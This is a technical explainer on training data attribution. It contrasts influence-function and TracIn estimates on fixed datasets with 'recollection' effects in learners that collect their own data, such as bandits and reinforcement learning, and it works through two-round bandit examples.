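# How one training observation affects a learner that collects its own data

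## Removing one observation: fixed datasets and self-collecting learners

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour to individual pieces of its training data. Its basic quantity is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a chosen outcome, such as the error on a test question, when one observation contributes nothing to learning. Engineers use estimates of this effect to find mislabelled examples and choose data for the next training run.

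Most of the theory assumes a fixed dataset, meaning training data whose contents do not depend on the learner. Someone gathers the photographs or text beforehand, and removing one item leaves the others unchanged. Many systems are instead self-collecting learners, whose current state affects which data they receive next. A program that picks news stories for readers gets clicks only on the stories it showed. A game-playing agent learns from games it played itself, and a language model in the later stages of training often learns from its own answers. Removing one observation from such a learner changes both which data it receives later and what it learns from them.

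### Leaving one example out of a fixed dataset

Suppose a learner predicts a single number from the training values 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10. It picks the prediction with the smallest average loss, where the loss on a value is half the squared distance to it. The best prediction is the mean, 5. Without the 10 it is 3.75, so the leave-one-out effect of the 10 on the prediction is −1.25. The effect can also be measured on the loss at a test value. If the test value is 6, removing the 10 raises the loss from 0.5 to 2.53, an effect of +2.03, so the 10 was helping.

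For a neural network, the same calculation takes one full retraining per example. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, avoid the retraining. In the form that Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive, the effect of removing example z on the test loss is

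change in test loss ≈ (1/N) · g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

N is the number of training examples. The gradient g(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes as each parameter moves, and g(test) does the same for the test example. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how sharply that loss curves. Reading from right to left, g(z) is the pull that z exerted on the parameters, H⁻¹ converts the removal of that pull into a shift in the best parameters, and g(test) converts that shift into a change in test loss. In the worked example, g(z) is 5 − 10 = −5, g(test) is 5 − 6 = −1, H is 1 and N is 5, so the formula gives 1, while the true change is 2.03. The formula is off because it extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny reduction in z's weight to its complete removal, and here z is a fifth of the data. In a large dataset, one training example is a much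 smaller share, so the extrapolation is shorter.

TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run instead. Gradient descent trains a model by many small steps, each of which moves the parameters against the gradient by an amount that the learning rate η sets. A step on example z lowers the test loss by roughly η · g(test)ᵀ g(z). If the product is negative, the step raises the test loss, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. TracIn adds these products up over saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints:

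TracIn(z, test) = Σₜ ηₜ · gₜ(test)ᵀ gₜ(z)

It needs no Hessian, but it assumes that training visits every example once between consecutive checkpoints, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains. In either formula, a positive score means the training example helped on the test case.

### Why even the fixed-dataset effect is delicate

Influence functions work well when the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. The standard case is logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. For neural networks, Bae and colleagues found a poor match with retraining and split the mismatch into five parts, three of which dominated. First, a network retrained from a random start can settle at a different low point of the loss. Second, practitioners add a damping term so that they can invert H, and this ties the estimate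 to the current parameters. Third, training usually stops before the loss reaches its lowest point, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer. The other two parts, errors in the linear approximation and in solving the equations, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They concluded that influence functions are good estimates of how the model would change if the example were removed while the model's predictions were kept close to the current ones.

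Influence scores become less accurate as training continues. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) took a partly trained BERT, a language model, and trained it further with one example slightly downweighted. They kept the order of the batches (the small groups of examples used for each step) and the random number generators the same, so the runs differed only in that weight. Influence scores predicted the resulting loss changes well for a few steps. The correlation then dropped and wavered around zero, because runs that start with a tiny difference diverge exponentially. On an image classifier, the correlation was lower from the start and also faded.

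Schioppa and colleagues also identified a term that TracIn leaves out. TracIn adds up the steps as if removing an example at one step did not affect later steps. Suppose the five-number learner starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value in turn (η = 0.5), with 2, 4, 4 and 5 always in that order. Removing the 10 lowers the final prediction by 2.94 if it comes last, but by only 0.31 if it comes first, because each of the four later steps halves the remaining difference. With 6 as the test value, TracIn scores the early 10 at 30 and the late 10 at 5.5. This ranks them in the wrong order, since removing the early 10 raises the final test loss by 0.54 and removing the late one raises it by 1.19. Steps this large exaggerate the problem, but TracIn omits the same term in a real network.

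The example also shows that it matters *when* a learner uses an observation. An occurrence is one particular use of an observation at one moment of training, as opposed to its content, which may come up again. An influence function depends only on the final model, so it gives two copies of the same example identical scores wherever they stood in the sequence. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, work with an alternative that Hara and colleagues had introduced in 2019. They remove the example from a single step s, leave every later batch as it was, and compare the final models. The standard estimate is

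change in final test loss ≈ ηₛ · g(test)ᵀ [(I − ηH) … (I − ηH)] gₛ(z)

with one factor in the bracket for each later step, built from that step's own learning rate and Hessian. The bracket is the general version of the repeated halving above. Wang and colleagues used a faster approximation of this formula on Pythia-410M, a small language model, and found that training data had high influence on the final model during a very brief opening phase. A long stretch of low influence followed, and then a gradual rise towards the end. Later data can also make earlier data redundant: an early text on quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow.

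The discussion so far describes a single run, but training involves random initial parameters and random batches, so the same dataset yields a different model each time. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as a shift in the whole distribution of outcomes over runs. In a small regression problem, removing the data point that most affected this distribution made the retrained models disagree sharply with one another but moved the average prediction only modestly, and removing a different point moved the average most. The randomness also means that checking influence scores against the results of retraining takes a lot of compute. A common measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between summed influence scores and the measured effect of removing groups of data and retraining. *Efficient and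 Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) averages over 40 random groups of five retraining seeds to get its reference LDS values.

Two methods of computing influence can rank training examples differently although neither contains an error, even when the model is convex and the computation is exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested this with logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where the optimum is unique. They computed influence exactly and changed one part of its definition at a time. Rankings by the loss on a test picture differed from rankings by the model's raw output for the correct class. The ranking for a single gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking for full re-optimisation after a tiny change in a training example's weight.

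In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared attribution scores with the true effects of single-step removals. They traced much of the error to formulas that assume plain gradient descent, while most modern training uses AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. A formula that accounts for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tried, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training.

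Even when a score is faithful, the highest-scoring examples may not be the ones a person would expect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but some lacked the pattern or fact.

Deng and colleagues treat the makeup of the batches as an easy part of the problem because one can reuse the recorded training log. That is correct for a fixed dataset. They test only supervised classification and language modelling, and leave reinforcement learning to future work.

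### Learners that collect their own data

The simplest self-collecting learner plays a bandit, a problem named after the slot machine. In each round it pulls one of several arms and sees the reward for that arm only. Its policy is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, uses a bandit with two arms, 1 and 0, whose rewards are either 1 or 0. The policy is a single number p, the probability of pulling arm 1. Learning acts on the log-odds of p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)):

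- a rewarded pull of arm 1 adds η · w / p to the log-odds
- a rewarded pull of arm 0 subtracts η · w / (1 − p)
- an unrewarded pull changes nothing

The learning weight w is normally 1. With η = 0.5, a rewarded pull of arm 1 raises the log-odds from 0 to 1, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.73.

Reinforcement learning extends this to actions that change the learner's situation. A step to the left in a maze earns a reward now or later and determines which squares the agent can reach next. A rollout is a stretch of the current policy's behaviour that is then used for training. A round consists of collecting data with the current policy and then updating the policy on that data.

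Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, is a widely used algorithm of this kind. In each round the agent acts with its current policy and, for every step, stores the situation, the action, the probability the policy gave that action, and the reward in a rollout buffer. A second network predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. The advantage estimate of an action is the reward that followed minus the reward this network predicted. Later predictions often stand in for rewards not yet seen. PPO then makes several passes over the buffer, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering it for those with negative advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected the data. After these passes, PPO discards the buffer, and the updated policy fills a new one.

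Reinforcement post-training applies the same cycle to a language model already trained on a large body of text. The model receives prompts and writes answers, called rollouts. A grader scores the answers. It may be another model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. The update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts usually come from a fixed list, but each new batch of answers comes from the most recently updated model.

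### Two effects and two channels

Suppose the bandit learner above pulled arm 1 in both rounds and got a reward each time. Its p rose from 0.5 to 0.73 and then to 0.84. What did the first observation contribute?

One way to answer is to set the first round's learning weight to 0 and feed the learner the second round as recorded. Then p stays at 0.5 after the first round and reaches 0.73 after the second, so the effect on the final p is −0.11. This is the fixed-log effect, meaning the leave-one-out effect with all later data kept as recorded. Rege calls it replay, but it is unrelated to the replay buffers in which some agents store old experience.

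But the altered learner might never have produced that second round. It would have pulled arm 1 with probability 0.5, whereas the real learner did so with probability 0.73. The recollection effect is the leave-one-out effect when the altered learner collects its later data afresh. Because those data are random, the effect is the altered learner's final outcome, averaged over everything that could follow, minus the same average for the unaltered learner. Rege calls this a conditional intervention, the condition being that history up to and including the observation stays as it happened. Fixing the later data too would give the fixed-log effect again, and if less were fixed, the result would no longer concern that particular observation.

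An observation can reach the final learner by two routes:

- **Update channel:** observation → parameters → what later updates do on given data → final learner
- **Collection channel:** observation → parameters → policy → which later data the learner collects → final learner

The fixed-log effect contains only the update channel. The recollection effect contains both, and a line of algebra separates them. Write c for one possible continuation, meaning everything that happens after the observation. Let Q(c) be its probability for the unaltered learner and F(c) the final outcome that it leads to, and let Q′(c) and F′(c) be the same quantities for the altered learner. Then

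recollection effect = Σ Q′(c) F′(c) − Σ Q(c) F(c)

= Σ Q(c) [F′(c) − F(c)] + Σ [Q′(c) − Q(c)] F′(c)

The sum of Q(c) [F′(c) − F(c)] over continuations c is the fixed-log effect averaged over the continuations that the unaltered learner could have encountered. The sum of [Q′(c) − Q(c)] F′(c) is the contribution of changed data collection. Rege's Proposition 1 covers the case where the distribution of later data, given the history so far, does not depend on the learner's state. Q′ then equals Q, so the collection term is zero and the recollection effect equals the average fixed-log effect.

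Ordinary training on a shuffled dataset satisfies this condition because the shuffle does not depend on the model. The bandit would also satisfy it if a coin flip outside the learner picked the arm in every later round. Later data may still depend on earlier data, as long as they do not depend on the learner's state. The agreement holds only on average, and the fixed-log effect for one recorded continuation can be far from the mean.

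When the learner picks its own arms, the collection term can be positive or negative, and it can outweigh the update term. Rege proves that in some two-round bandits the two effects have opposite signs.

### What removal means, and three choices

In these definitions, removing an observation means setting its learning weight to zero, so the learner learns nothing from it. The observation stays in the history. An agent that stepped left in a maze, for example, is still on the left-hand square. Rege takes this convention from influence functions, which also reduce an example's weight. What would have happened without the event is a separate question. For an agent, its answer can differ greatly from the effect of setting the weight to zero, because without the step left the agent would be on another square.

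Every attribution question also involves choosing what to remove, what happens to later data, and which outcome to measure. Rege sets out these three choices as a taxonomy. Methods that seem to be alternatives often differ in one of them.

| Question | Unit removed | Later data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | A dataset example, in all its uses | The rest of the fixed dataset | Usually the loss on a test example |
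| Single-step removal, as in Wang and colleagues | One occurrence | The recorded batches | The final model's loss on a validation example |
| Recollection effect, as in Rege | One occurrence | Data that the altered learner collects | Any measure of the final learner, such as its expected reward |

Li and colleagues also divide the question into three parts, but theirs are the behaviour measured, the intervention on the example, and the training process that produces a new model after the intervention. They take the training set as given, so they do not consider what data the learner would have collected after the intervention.

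Every influence score for a self-collecting learner needs a statement of whether it treats later data as fixed or free to change, because the score alone doesn't show this. Some influence scores for PPO avoid most of the issue by using only the latest buffer and a nearby checkpoint. Studies that follow an observation further need to specify which effect they check their scores against. *RL-IF* (2026), a method for online reinforcement learning, reports separate tests with later rollouts held fixed and free to change.

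## A two-round bandit where the two effects have opposite signs

Rege proves the sign reversal with a two-round bandit, which is small enough to check by hand. The learner is the two-armed one from the previous section. Its log-odds rise by η/p after a rewarded pull of arm 1 and fall by η/(1 − p) after a rewarded pull of arm 0, where η is the learning rate, or step size.

Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm is called importance weighting. It gives more weight to rewards from arms the learner seldom pulls, because the learner sees those rewards less often. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward with probability μ₁ and arm 0 with probability μ₀. The average change in the log-odds over one round is then p · μ₁ · η/p − (1 − p) · μ₀ · η/(1 − p), which equals η(μ₁ − μ₀). The policy p cancels, so the log-odds move towards the better arm at the same average speed whatever the current policy. Exp3,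 a standard bandit algorithm, uses the same weighting on losses instead of rewards, as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) describes.

### The worked example

The learner starts with p = 1/4, so its log-odds are −ln 3. In the first round it pulls arm 1 and gets a reward of 1. The first step size is (ln 3)/4, and dividing it by 1/4 gives a step of ln 3, which raises the log-odds to 0 and p to 1/2. If the first observation has a learning weight of 0, p stays at 1/4.

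Rege's proof covers a range of values for the second round. Take a second step size of 2, let arm 1 always pay, and let arm 0 pay with probability 0.95. The outcome of interest is the final probability of arm 1. Only three things can happen in the second round:

| Second round | Its probability, original learner | Its probability, altered learner | Final p, original learner | Final p, altered learner | Change in final p |
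|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, paid | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.982 | 0.999 | +0.017 |
| Arm 0, paid | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.018 | 0.023 | +0.005 |
| Arm 0, not paid | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.250 |

The original learner's final p averages 0.512. For the average fixed-log effect, we average the altered learner's final values using the original learner's second-round probabilities. This gives 0.5165, so removing the first observation raises the final probability of arm 1 by about 0.004. For the recollection effect, we average the same values using the altered learner's own second-round probabilities. This gives 0.275, so removal lowers the final probability by about 0.24.

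Observing a rewarded pull of arm 1 nearly doubled the expected final probability of pulling arm 1, but an engineer working from the recorded data would conclude that it had made the learner slightly less likely to pull that arm. The engineer would get the sign wrong in 97.5% of runs, because removing the observation raises the final p on both rewarded paths.

The effects of removal on expected reward still have opposite signs, but they are much smaller because the arms are almost equally good. The final policy earns 0.95 + 0.05p on average, so removal changes expected reward by +0.0002 on the fixed log and −0.012 under recollection.

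### Why the signs differ

On a fixed path, the altered learner starts the second round less likely to pull arm 1, but takes a larger step towards it. With importance weighting, a rewarded pull of arm 1 adds 2/p to the log-odds, where p is the probability of pulling arm 1. That is 4 for the unaltered learner, whose p is 1/2, and 8 for the altered learner, whose p is 1/4. The altered learner starts 1.1 lower and gains 4 more, so it finishes higher.

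The altered learner also ends higher on the path where arm 0 pays. The downward step is 2/(1 − p), which is 4 for the original learner and 2.67 for the altered one, so the altered learner starts 1.1 lower but falls 1.33 less. It ends lower only on the unpaid path, where neither learner moves.

These differences are small because both learners end with p close to 0 or 1 after any rewarded pull, and which value they approach depends almost entirely on the arm they pull. A pull of arm 1 leads to a final p near 1. The original learner pulls arm 1 half the time, and the altered learner pulls it a quarter of the time. The first observation had most of its effect by changing the choice of arm, which the fixed log holds constant.

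Longer runs with this kind of update can also depend heavily on early pulls. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a two-armed learner that divides by p in the same way and also subtracts a constant baseline from each reward. The better arm paid 1 and the worse arm 0. With a baseline of −1, pulling either arm made the learner more likely to pull it again, which they call committal behaviour. In 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse arm at three increasing step sizes. They also proved that such a learner has a positive probability of pulling the worse arm forever.

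Rege's main text gives a different explanation of the reversal, in which the learner pulls the worse arm and gets zero reward. On the fixed log the observation looks harmful, but the zero reward had pushed the learner towards the better arm, so removing it leaves the learner worse off. This cannot happen to the learner in the proof. Its update multiplies by the reward, so a zero reward changes nothing whatever the learning weight, and removing the observation has exactly zero effect under either definition. The observation in the proof is a rewarded pull of the better arm. A learner with a positive baseline would respond to a zero reward, because the reward minus the baseline would be negative. The main text's explanation might fit such a learner, but the theorem does not cover that learner.

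### Separating the two terms with the product rule

The previous section split the effect of full removal into an update term and a collection term. In the worked example, the terms are +0.004 and −0.241, for a total effect of −0.237. Rege's Theorem 1 gives the corresponding split for a very small change in the observation's weight.

Give the observation a learning weight of 1 + ε, so that ε = 0 is ordinary training and ε = −1 is removal. The probability Q(c) of a continuation and its final outcome F(c) now both depend on ε. The expected outcome is Σ Q(c) F(c). Differentiating each product at ε = 0 gives

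d(expected outcome)/dε = Σ Q(c) · dF(c)/dε + Σ dQ(c)/dε · F(c)

The sum with dF(c)/dε is the expected fixed-log effect of a small change in weight. The sum with dQ(c)/dε comes from the shift in the probabilities of later data. Rege calls these derivatives influences. They measure the effect of adding weight, so a positive influence corresponds to a negative effect of removal.

In the example, the fixed-log part of the influence is −0.012 and the part from changed data is +0.258, for a total of +0.246. Linear extrapolation to full removal predicts effects of +0.012 on the fixed log and −0.246 under recollection. The true effects are +0.004 and −0.237, so the extrapolation gets both signs right but approximates the recollection effect well and the fixed-log effect poorly.

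The term for changed data has a more readable version. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the changes dQ(c)/dε sum to 0, and subtracting the same constant from every F(c) leaves the total unchanged. Rege subtracts the outcome for the learner as it stood just after the observation, F(now):

gap = Σ dQ(c)/dε · [F(c) − F(now)]

The gap is the recollection influence minus the expected fixed-log influence. Each continuation contributes the rate at which its probability rises times how far it moves the outcome from its present value, F(now) = 1/2. Extra weight on the first observation makes a rewarded pull of arm 1 more likely, at a rate of 0.275, and this path raises the final p by 0.482, so it contributes 0.132. The extra weight makes a rewarded pull of arm 0 less likely, at a rate of 0.261, and this path lowers the final p by 0.482, so its contribution is also positive, at 0.126. The unrewarded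 path also becomes less likely, but it contributes nothing because the policy does not change on it.

The calculation needs dQ(c)/dε, which is easy to find here because p is the probability of pulling arm 1. This example doesn't show whether the derivative can be obtained from a log in other environments.

The same split appears in performative prediction, the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives the example of a bank that uses the number of open credit lines to predict default, which may lead customers to open more. The gradient of the bank's loss has one part for the model's fit to the present data and another for the change in the data.

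Izzo and colleagues also show what can go wrong when training leaves out the second part. In one example, the model has a single parameter θ, the loss on a data point z is zθ, and the average of z is a₁θ + a₀. The expected loss is therefore a₁θ² + a₀θ, and for positive a₁ the best θ is −a₀/(2a₁). Gradient descent that treats each new batch of data as fixed can settle only at −a₀/a₁, twice the best value, where the expected loss is 0, no better than at θ = 0. They study how to train a model rather than the influence of single observations, but the omitted term is of the same kind.

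### Three factors behind the gap

With more than two rounds, Rege writes the gap as a sum of one contribution from each later round. The size of each contribution depends on three factors:

- **Propagation:** how far a change in the observation's weight has moved the learner's parameters by the start of that round.
- **Sensitivity of data collection:** how quickly the probabilities of what happens in that round change as the parameters move.
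- **Spread of outcomes:** the difference between the best and worst expected final outcomes that can follow from that round.

The product of propagation, sensitivity and spread is an upper limit on the round's contribution. The worked example has one later round, and its propagation is 0.275, the derivative of the second-round p with respect to the first observation's weight. The sensitivity is 1, because any increase in p shifts the same amount of probability from arm 0 to arm 1. The spread is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964. The limit is therefore 0.265, and the actual gap is 0.258, so the example is close to the worst case.

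If any factor is zero, the round adds nothing to the gap. The sensitivity is zero if a coin flip picks the arm. The spread is zero if every possible result of the round leads to the same expected outcome. Propagation depends on the updates in between, which can shrink or magnify the original change. If each update could double a difference in parameters, the limit would grow exponentially with the number of intervening rounds.

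### How general the reversal is

Rege's proof sets the policy after the first round to 1/2 and assumes that arm 1 always pays. At that point, the derivative of the final p along either paid path is −(η − 1)/cosh²(η), where η is the second step size and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. This derivative is negative only if η is above 1. In that case, the expected fixed-log influence also becomes negative as arm 0's chance of paying approaches 1, because paid paths then have nearly all the probability. The recollection influence stays positive because, in the same limit, it is proportional to tanh(η) − (η − 1)/cosh²(η), which is never below 0.76.

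The proof is about small changes in weight, and full removal behaves slightly differently. The following values come from the same example with only the second step size changed:

| Second step size | Average fixed-log effect of removal | Recollection effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.222 | −0.248 |
| 0.5 | −0.074 | −0.214 |
| 1 | +0.009 | −0.206 |
| 2 | +0.004 | −0.237 |
| 3 | −0.003 | −0.249 |

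With full removal, the two effects have opposite signs for step sizes from about 0.87 to about 2.4. The range begins below 1 because full removal returns the policy to 1/4, where dividing by p makes overshooting easier. It ends because very large steps push both learners to the same extremes after any rewarded pull, so the rare unrewarded path determines the sign of the average.

These step sizes are large. The usual formula for Exp3's step size, √(2 ln K / (KT)) for K arms and T rounds, gives 0.59 for two arms and two rounds. With that step size, the fixed-log effect has the correct sign, but it is less than a quarter the size of the recollection effect (−0.048 compared with −0.209).

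The reversal also requires both arms to give a reward nearly all the time. With a second step size of 2, arm 0 must give a reward more than 91.5% of the time for the reversal to appear under full removal, but only more than 86.8% of the time for it to appear under a small change in weight. Between these values, the derivative on the fixed log gives the wrong sign for full removal. For example, if arm 0 gives a reward 90% of the time, the derivative's linear prediction is +0.005 and the true effect is −0.002. Even with the most favourable step size, about 1.55, the reversal under a small change in weight requires arm 0 to give a reward more than 83% of the time when p is 1/2 and arm 1 always gives a reward.

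The fixed-log effect computed from a single recorded log can have the wrong sign under milder conditions. After a rewarded pull of arm 1, two learners that start close together swap order if the step size is above p/(1 − p). This threshold is 1 at p = 1/2, but only 0.11 at p = 0.1. Suppose a first reward on arm 1 moves p from 0.1 to 0.2, which takes a step size of 0.08, and the second step size is 0.5. If the log shows a second rewarded pull of arm 1, removing the first observation raises the final p from 0.75 to 0.94, so someone with only this log would get an effect of +0.19. With the same chances of reward as before, the recollection effect is −0.10. The fixed-log effect averaged over all possible second rounds is −0.01, which has the correct sign but is a tenth of the size.

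The overshooting comes from the division by p, which many policy-gradient methods don't use. *Small steps no more* (2025) studies the plain gradient bandit. With two arms, a rewarded pull of arm 1 raises the log-odds by 2η(1 − p), and a rewarded pull of arm 0 lowers them by 2ηp. These steps are bounded and shrink as the learner becomes more certain of the arm it pulls. The paper proves that this learner converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size, if no two arms have the same average reward. Chung and colleagues' learner instead uses natural policy gradient. *Small steps no more* notes that this method is faster when exact gradients are available but can commit to a worse arm when it learns from its own samples.

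With step sizes of 2 or less, the plain update never swaps the order of two learners on the same path, so the fixed-log effect has the correct sign on every log. Suppose we repeat the worked example with this update, using a second step size of 2 and a first step that still moves p from 1/4 to 1/2. The average fixed-log effect is then −0.016 and the recollection effect is −0.205. The signs now agree, but the fixed-log effect is still less than a tenth the size of the recollection effect. The error in size is therefore a more general concern than the error in sign.

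### Small steps and many rounds

Rege's Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the gap is small. Suppose that p always stays between c and 1 − c, for some c below 1/2, and that no step size exceeds c/(1 − c). For an observation in round t of T,

|gap| ≤ L · (T − t) · ηₜ · (ηₜ₊₁ + … + η_T) / (16c³)

L is the largest slope of the outcome as a function of the final p, so it is 1 when the outcome is p itself. If all the step sizes equal η and the number of rounds is fixed, the gap is of order η². The fixed-log influence is usually of order η, so the gap becomes negligible relative to it as η shrinks.

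The limit on the step size prevents overshooting, because p/(1 − p) and its counterpart for arm 0, (1 − p)/p, can't fall below c/(1 − c). Under these conditions, the observation shifts any later p by at most ηₜ/(4c) per unit of weight. These shifts change the log-probability of the later data by at most (T − t)ηₜ/(4c²). The later updates can move the outcome by at most L/(4c) times the sum of their step sizes. Multiplying the last two limits gives the bound.

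The bound can be tight when there is one later round. Suppose p starts at 1/2, both step sizes are 0.01, and the first round is a rewarded pull of arm 1. The policy stays between 0.49 and 0.51, so the bound with c = 0.49 is 0.000053, close to the true gap of 0.000049. The fixed-log influence is about 0.005, so ignoring the collection channel causes an error of about 1%.

If the same learner runs for 100 later rounds, its policy must stay between 0.15 and 0.85, so c can be 0.15. The bound is then 18.5, while the largest possible fixed-log influence under the same conditions is 0.017. The bound is too loose to be useful, because it allows an error about a thousand times the size of the quantity it is meant to check. With equal step sizes, the bound grows with the square of the number of later rounds.

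A loose bound does not prove that the real gap is large, so it helps that we can estimate the gap separately here if the outcome is the final log-odds. The first reward adds 0.02 to the log-odds. Under recollection, the average step in every later round is η(μ₁ − μ₀) regardless of the policy, so removing the first reward lowers the average final log-odds by 0.02, however many rounds follow.

The difference shrinks on a fixed log. A rewarded pull of arm 1 multiplies a small difference in log-odds by 1 − η(1 − p)/p, and a rewarded pull of arm 0 multiplies it by 1 − ηp/(1 − p). Arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 gives one 95% of the time, so the average factor over the original learner's possible pulls and rewards in one round is between 0.99 and 0.9905. After 100 rounds, between 37% and 39% of the difference is left. The fixed-log effect therefore leaves out more than 60% of the recollection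 effect, even though the step size η is only 0.01 and no path overshoots.

For this learner, reasoning that treats the log as fixed works only if the step size times the number of later rounds is small. The error may not show up after only a few rounds. In the two-round PPO experiments of *RL-IF*, adding a term for the effect on data collection barely changed how well the influence scores predicted the effects of removing data.

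## Two environments that the same log cannot tell apart

We could calculate the recollection effect in the two-round bandit because we knew that removing the observation lowered the learner's probability of pulling arm 1 in the second round from 1/2 to 1/4. Someone with only a training log may not know this. Rege proves that in some environments no amount of data from the original learner is enough to work out the effect. In others, reweighting the recorded data is enough.

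### A family of environments with identical logs

The proof of the negative result uses a learner whose state is a single number, θ. The first round is always the same, and the update after it sets θ to the observation's learning weight minus 1. So θ is 0 in ordinary training and −1 if we remove the observation. In the second round the environment produces a 1 with probability σ(γθ) and otherwise a 0, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and γ is a fixed number that measures how strongly the environment responds to θ. The learner then sets θ to the number it observed, and this final θ is the outcome of interest.

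In ordinary training, θ is 0 when the second round begins, so a 1 has probability σ(0) = 1/2 for every γ. Removing the first observation from any fixed log changes nothing, whatever the value of γ, because the final θ equals the value logged in the second round with or without that observation.

Under recollection, the altered learner enters the second round with θ = −1 and gets a 1 with probability σ(−γ), so the recollection effect of removal is σ(−γ) − 1/2. For a very small increase in weight, the recollection influence is γ/4.

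| γ | Chance of a 1 in ordinary training | Fixed-log effect of removal | Recollection influence | Recollection effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 | −0.482 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | +0.482 |

With γ = 4, the first observation raised the average final θ from 0.018 to 0.5. With γ = −4, it lowered the average from 0.982 to 0.5. A million runs of ordinary training would give about half a million 1s in either environment, because θ is 0 at the start of every second round. Similarly, the sales records of a shop that has always charged the same price don't show how many customers would buy at a higher price. We could tell the two environments apart with a small experiment that gives the first observation a weight of 1.5. This would make θ 0.5 in the second round, so 1s would appear 88% of the time with γ = 4 and 12% of the time with γ = −4.

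The theorem assumes the analyst has far more information than a real log contains: the exact probability of every continuation, and the final outcome on every continuation at every learning weight. Rege calls this the replay oracle. Even the replay oracle can't distinguish the two environments, because it leaves out dQ(c)/dε, the rate at which the probabilities of later data change with the observation's weight. The example is artificial, since the last update erases everything the learner had learned before. This makes the fixed-log effect exactly zero and the arithmetic short, but it doesn't cause the problem.

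In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) had made the general argument about the system that places advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Replaying stored data shows how a changed system would have performed only if we know every step between the change and the measurement. We know these steps for an image classifier, so we can run a new classifier on the stored pictures and compare its labels with the true ones. But a new model for scoring advertisements would show different ones, and the log has no clicks for advertisements that nobody saw. The choice of advertisements also changes the data that the system's click models later train on.

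### Reweighting recorded futures

Rege's positive result covers learners that affect later data only through their known action probabilities. Each later round consists of a situation x, an action a and a reward r. Situations and rewards may depend on everything that has happened, including earlier actions, but given that history and the current action, they must not depend on the learner's parameters. Rege calls this the action-only class. A maze belongs to it because the agent's next square depends on the step it took, not on the parameters that led to that step.

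The probability of a continuation c is a product of situation, action and reward probabilities. The situation and reward factors are the same for the original and the altered learner, so they cancel when we divide one learner's probability by the other's:

W(c) = Q′(c) / Q(c) = product over later rounds s of π′ₛ(aₛ | xₛ) / πₛ(aₛ | xₛ)

Here πₛ(aₛ | xₛ) is the probability that the original learner gave to the recorded action in round s. π′ₛ(aₛ | xₛ) is the probability that the altered learner would give it after training on the same recorded data up to that round. Then

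recollection effect = Σ Q(c) · [W(c) F′(c) − F(c)]

This is an average over the original learner's futures. For each recorded future, we run the altered learner through the data, as for the fixed-log effect, and note the probability it gives to each recorded action. We divide each probability by the one the original learner gave to the same action, then multiply the altered learner's final outcome by the product of these ratios.

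The formula requires overlap, meaning that every continuation the altered learner could produce must also be possible for the original learner. If the original learner never pulls some arm, the log contains no pulls of it to reweight. The analyst must also know the update rule and be able to calculate the outcome for any final learner. This is trivial when the outcome is the final p, but when the outcome is expected reward, the analyst must estimate from the log how often each arm gives a reward.

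We can check the formula on the two-round bandit. In the second round, the altered learner is half as likely as the original to pull arm 1 and 1.5 times as likely to pull arm 0. The weights are therefore 0.5 and 1.5, and the altered learner's average final p is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.475 × 1.5 × 0.0226 + 0.025 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.275

This matches the direct calculation.

A single recorded future gives a poor estimate of the effect of removal. In this example the estimate is −0.48 if the second round was a paid pull of arm 1, +0.02 if it was a paid pull of arm 0, and −0.125 if arm 0 did not pay. These estimates average to the true −0.237, but their standard deviation is 0.25. An engineer would need many futures that share the same history up to the observation, and could get them by restarting the original learner from a saved checkpoint. But the engineer could then also restart the altered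 learner and measure the effect directly. Reweighting saves work when there are many observations to score, because one set of futures serves every observation in the same round, while direct measurement needs a new set for each observation removed.

### Why long futures are hard to reweight

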